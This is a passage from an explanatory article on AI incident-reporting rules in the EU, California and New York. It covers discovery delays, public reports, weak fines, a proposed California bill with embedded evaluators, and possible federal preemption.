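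The EU's code offers a partial remedy. Companies that sign it must look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and must give users and other outsiders a way to report them, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The companies' own incident reports must include a timeline, the model's role and the root cause. The searches and outside reports could provide evidence about open-weight models that isn't in the developer's logs.

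#### What researchers will be able to use

California's reports could be used to estimate some of the missing delays between an incident and its discovery. Each report must give the date of the incident, and the developer must file it within 15 days of discovering the incident. If a report arrives 100 days after an incident, a developer that met the deadline discovered the incident between day 85 and day 100.

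The state also accepts reports from the public. In principle, its Office of Emergency Services could match these with developers' reports to make a capture-recapture estimate. But the law requires the office to review developers' reports and makes review of public reports optional.

Researchers won't see the individual reports, which are exempt from public-records requests. California must publish anonymised, aggregated information every year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. Totals alone would be of little use, because if California's first report contained no incidents, it could mean that nothing serious had happened, that the events fell below the threshold or that companies had failed to report. The state could make the figures much more informative, without naming anyone, by including the median delay, the type of release and the number of incidents that outsiders found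 first.

Fines may do little to improve reporting. In New York, the fine for a large developer's first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for being "large" under the act. A company that fears investigations or lost customers might rather pay the fine than report.

California may soon require more. On 7 December 2026, a state legislator introduced AB 1, which would require incidents like those of the summer to be reported within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would also place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers and let the state order companies to disclose information about an incident. The evaluators might find events that a company had overlooked or preferred not to report.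 They would help much less with open-weight models, because they could observe the developer's tests but not what people did with downloaded copies.

Congress could still limit what the states collect. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft that would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December. Courts might have to decide whether a duty to report incidents counts as regulating development.
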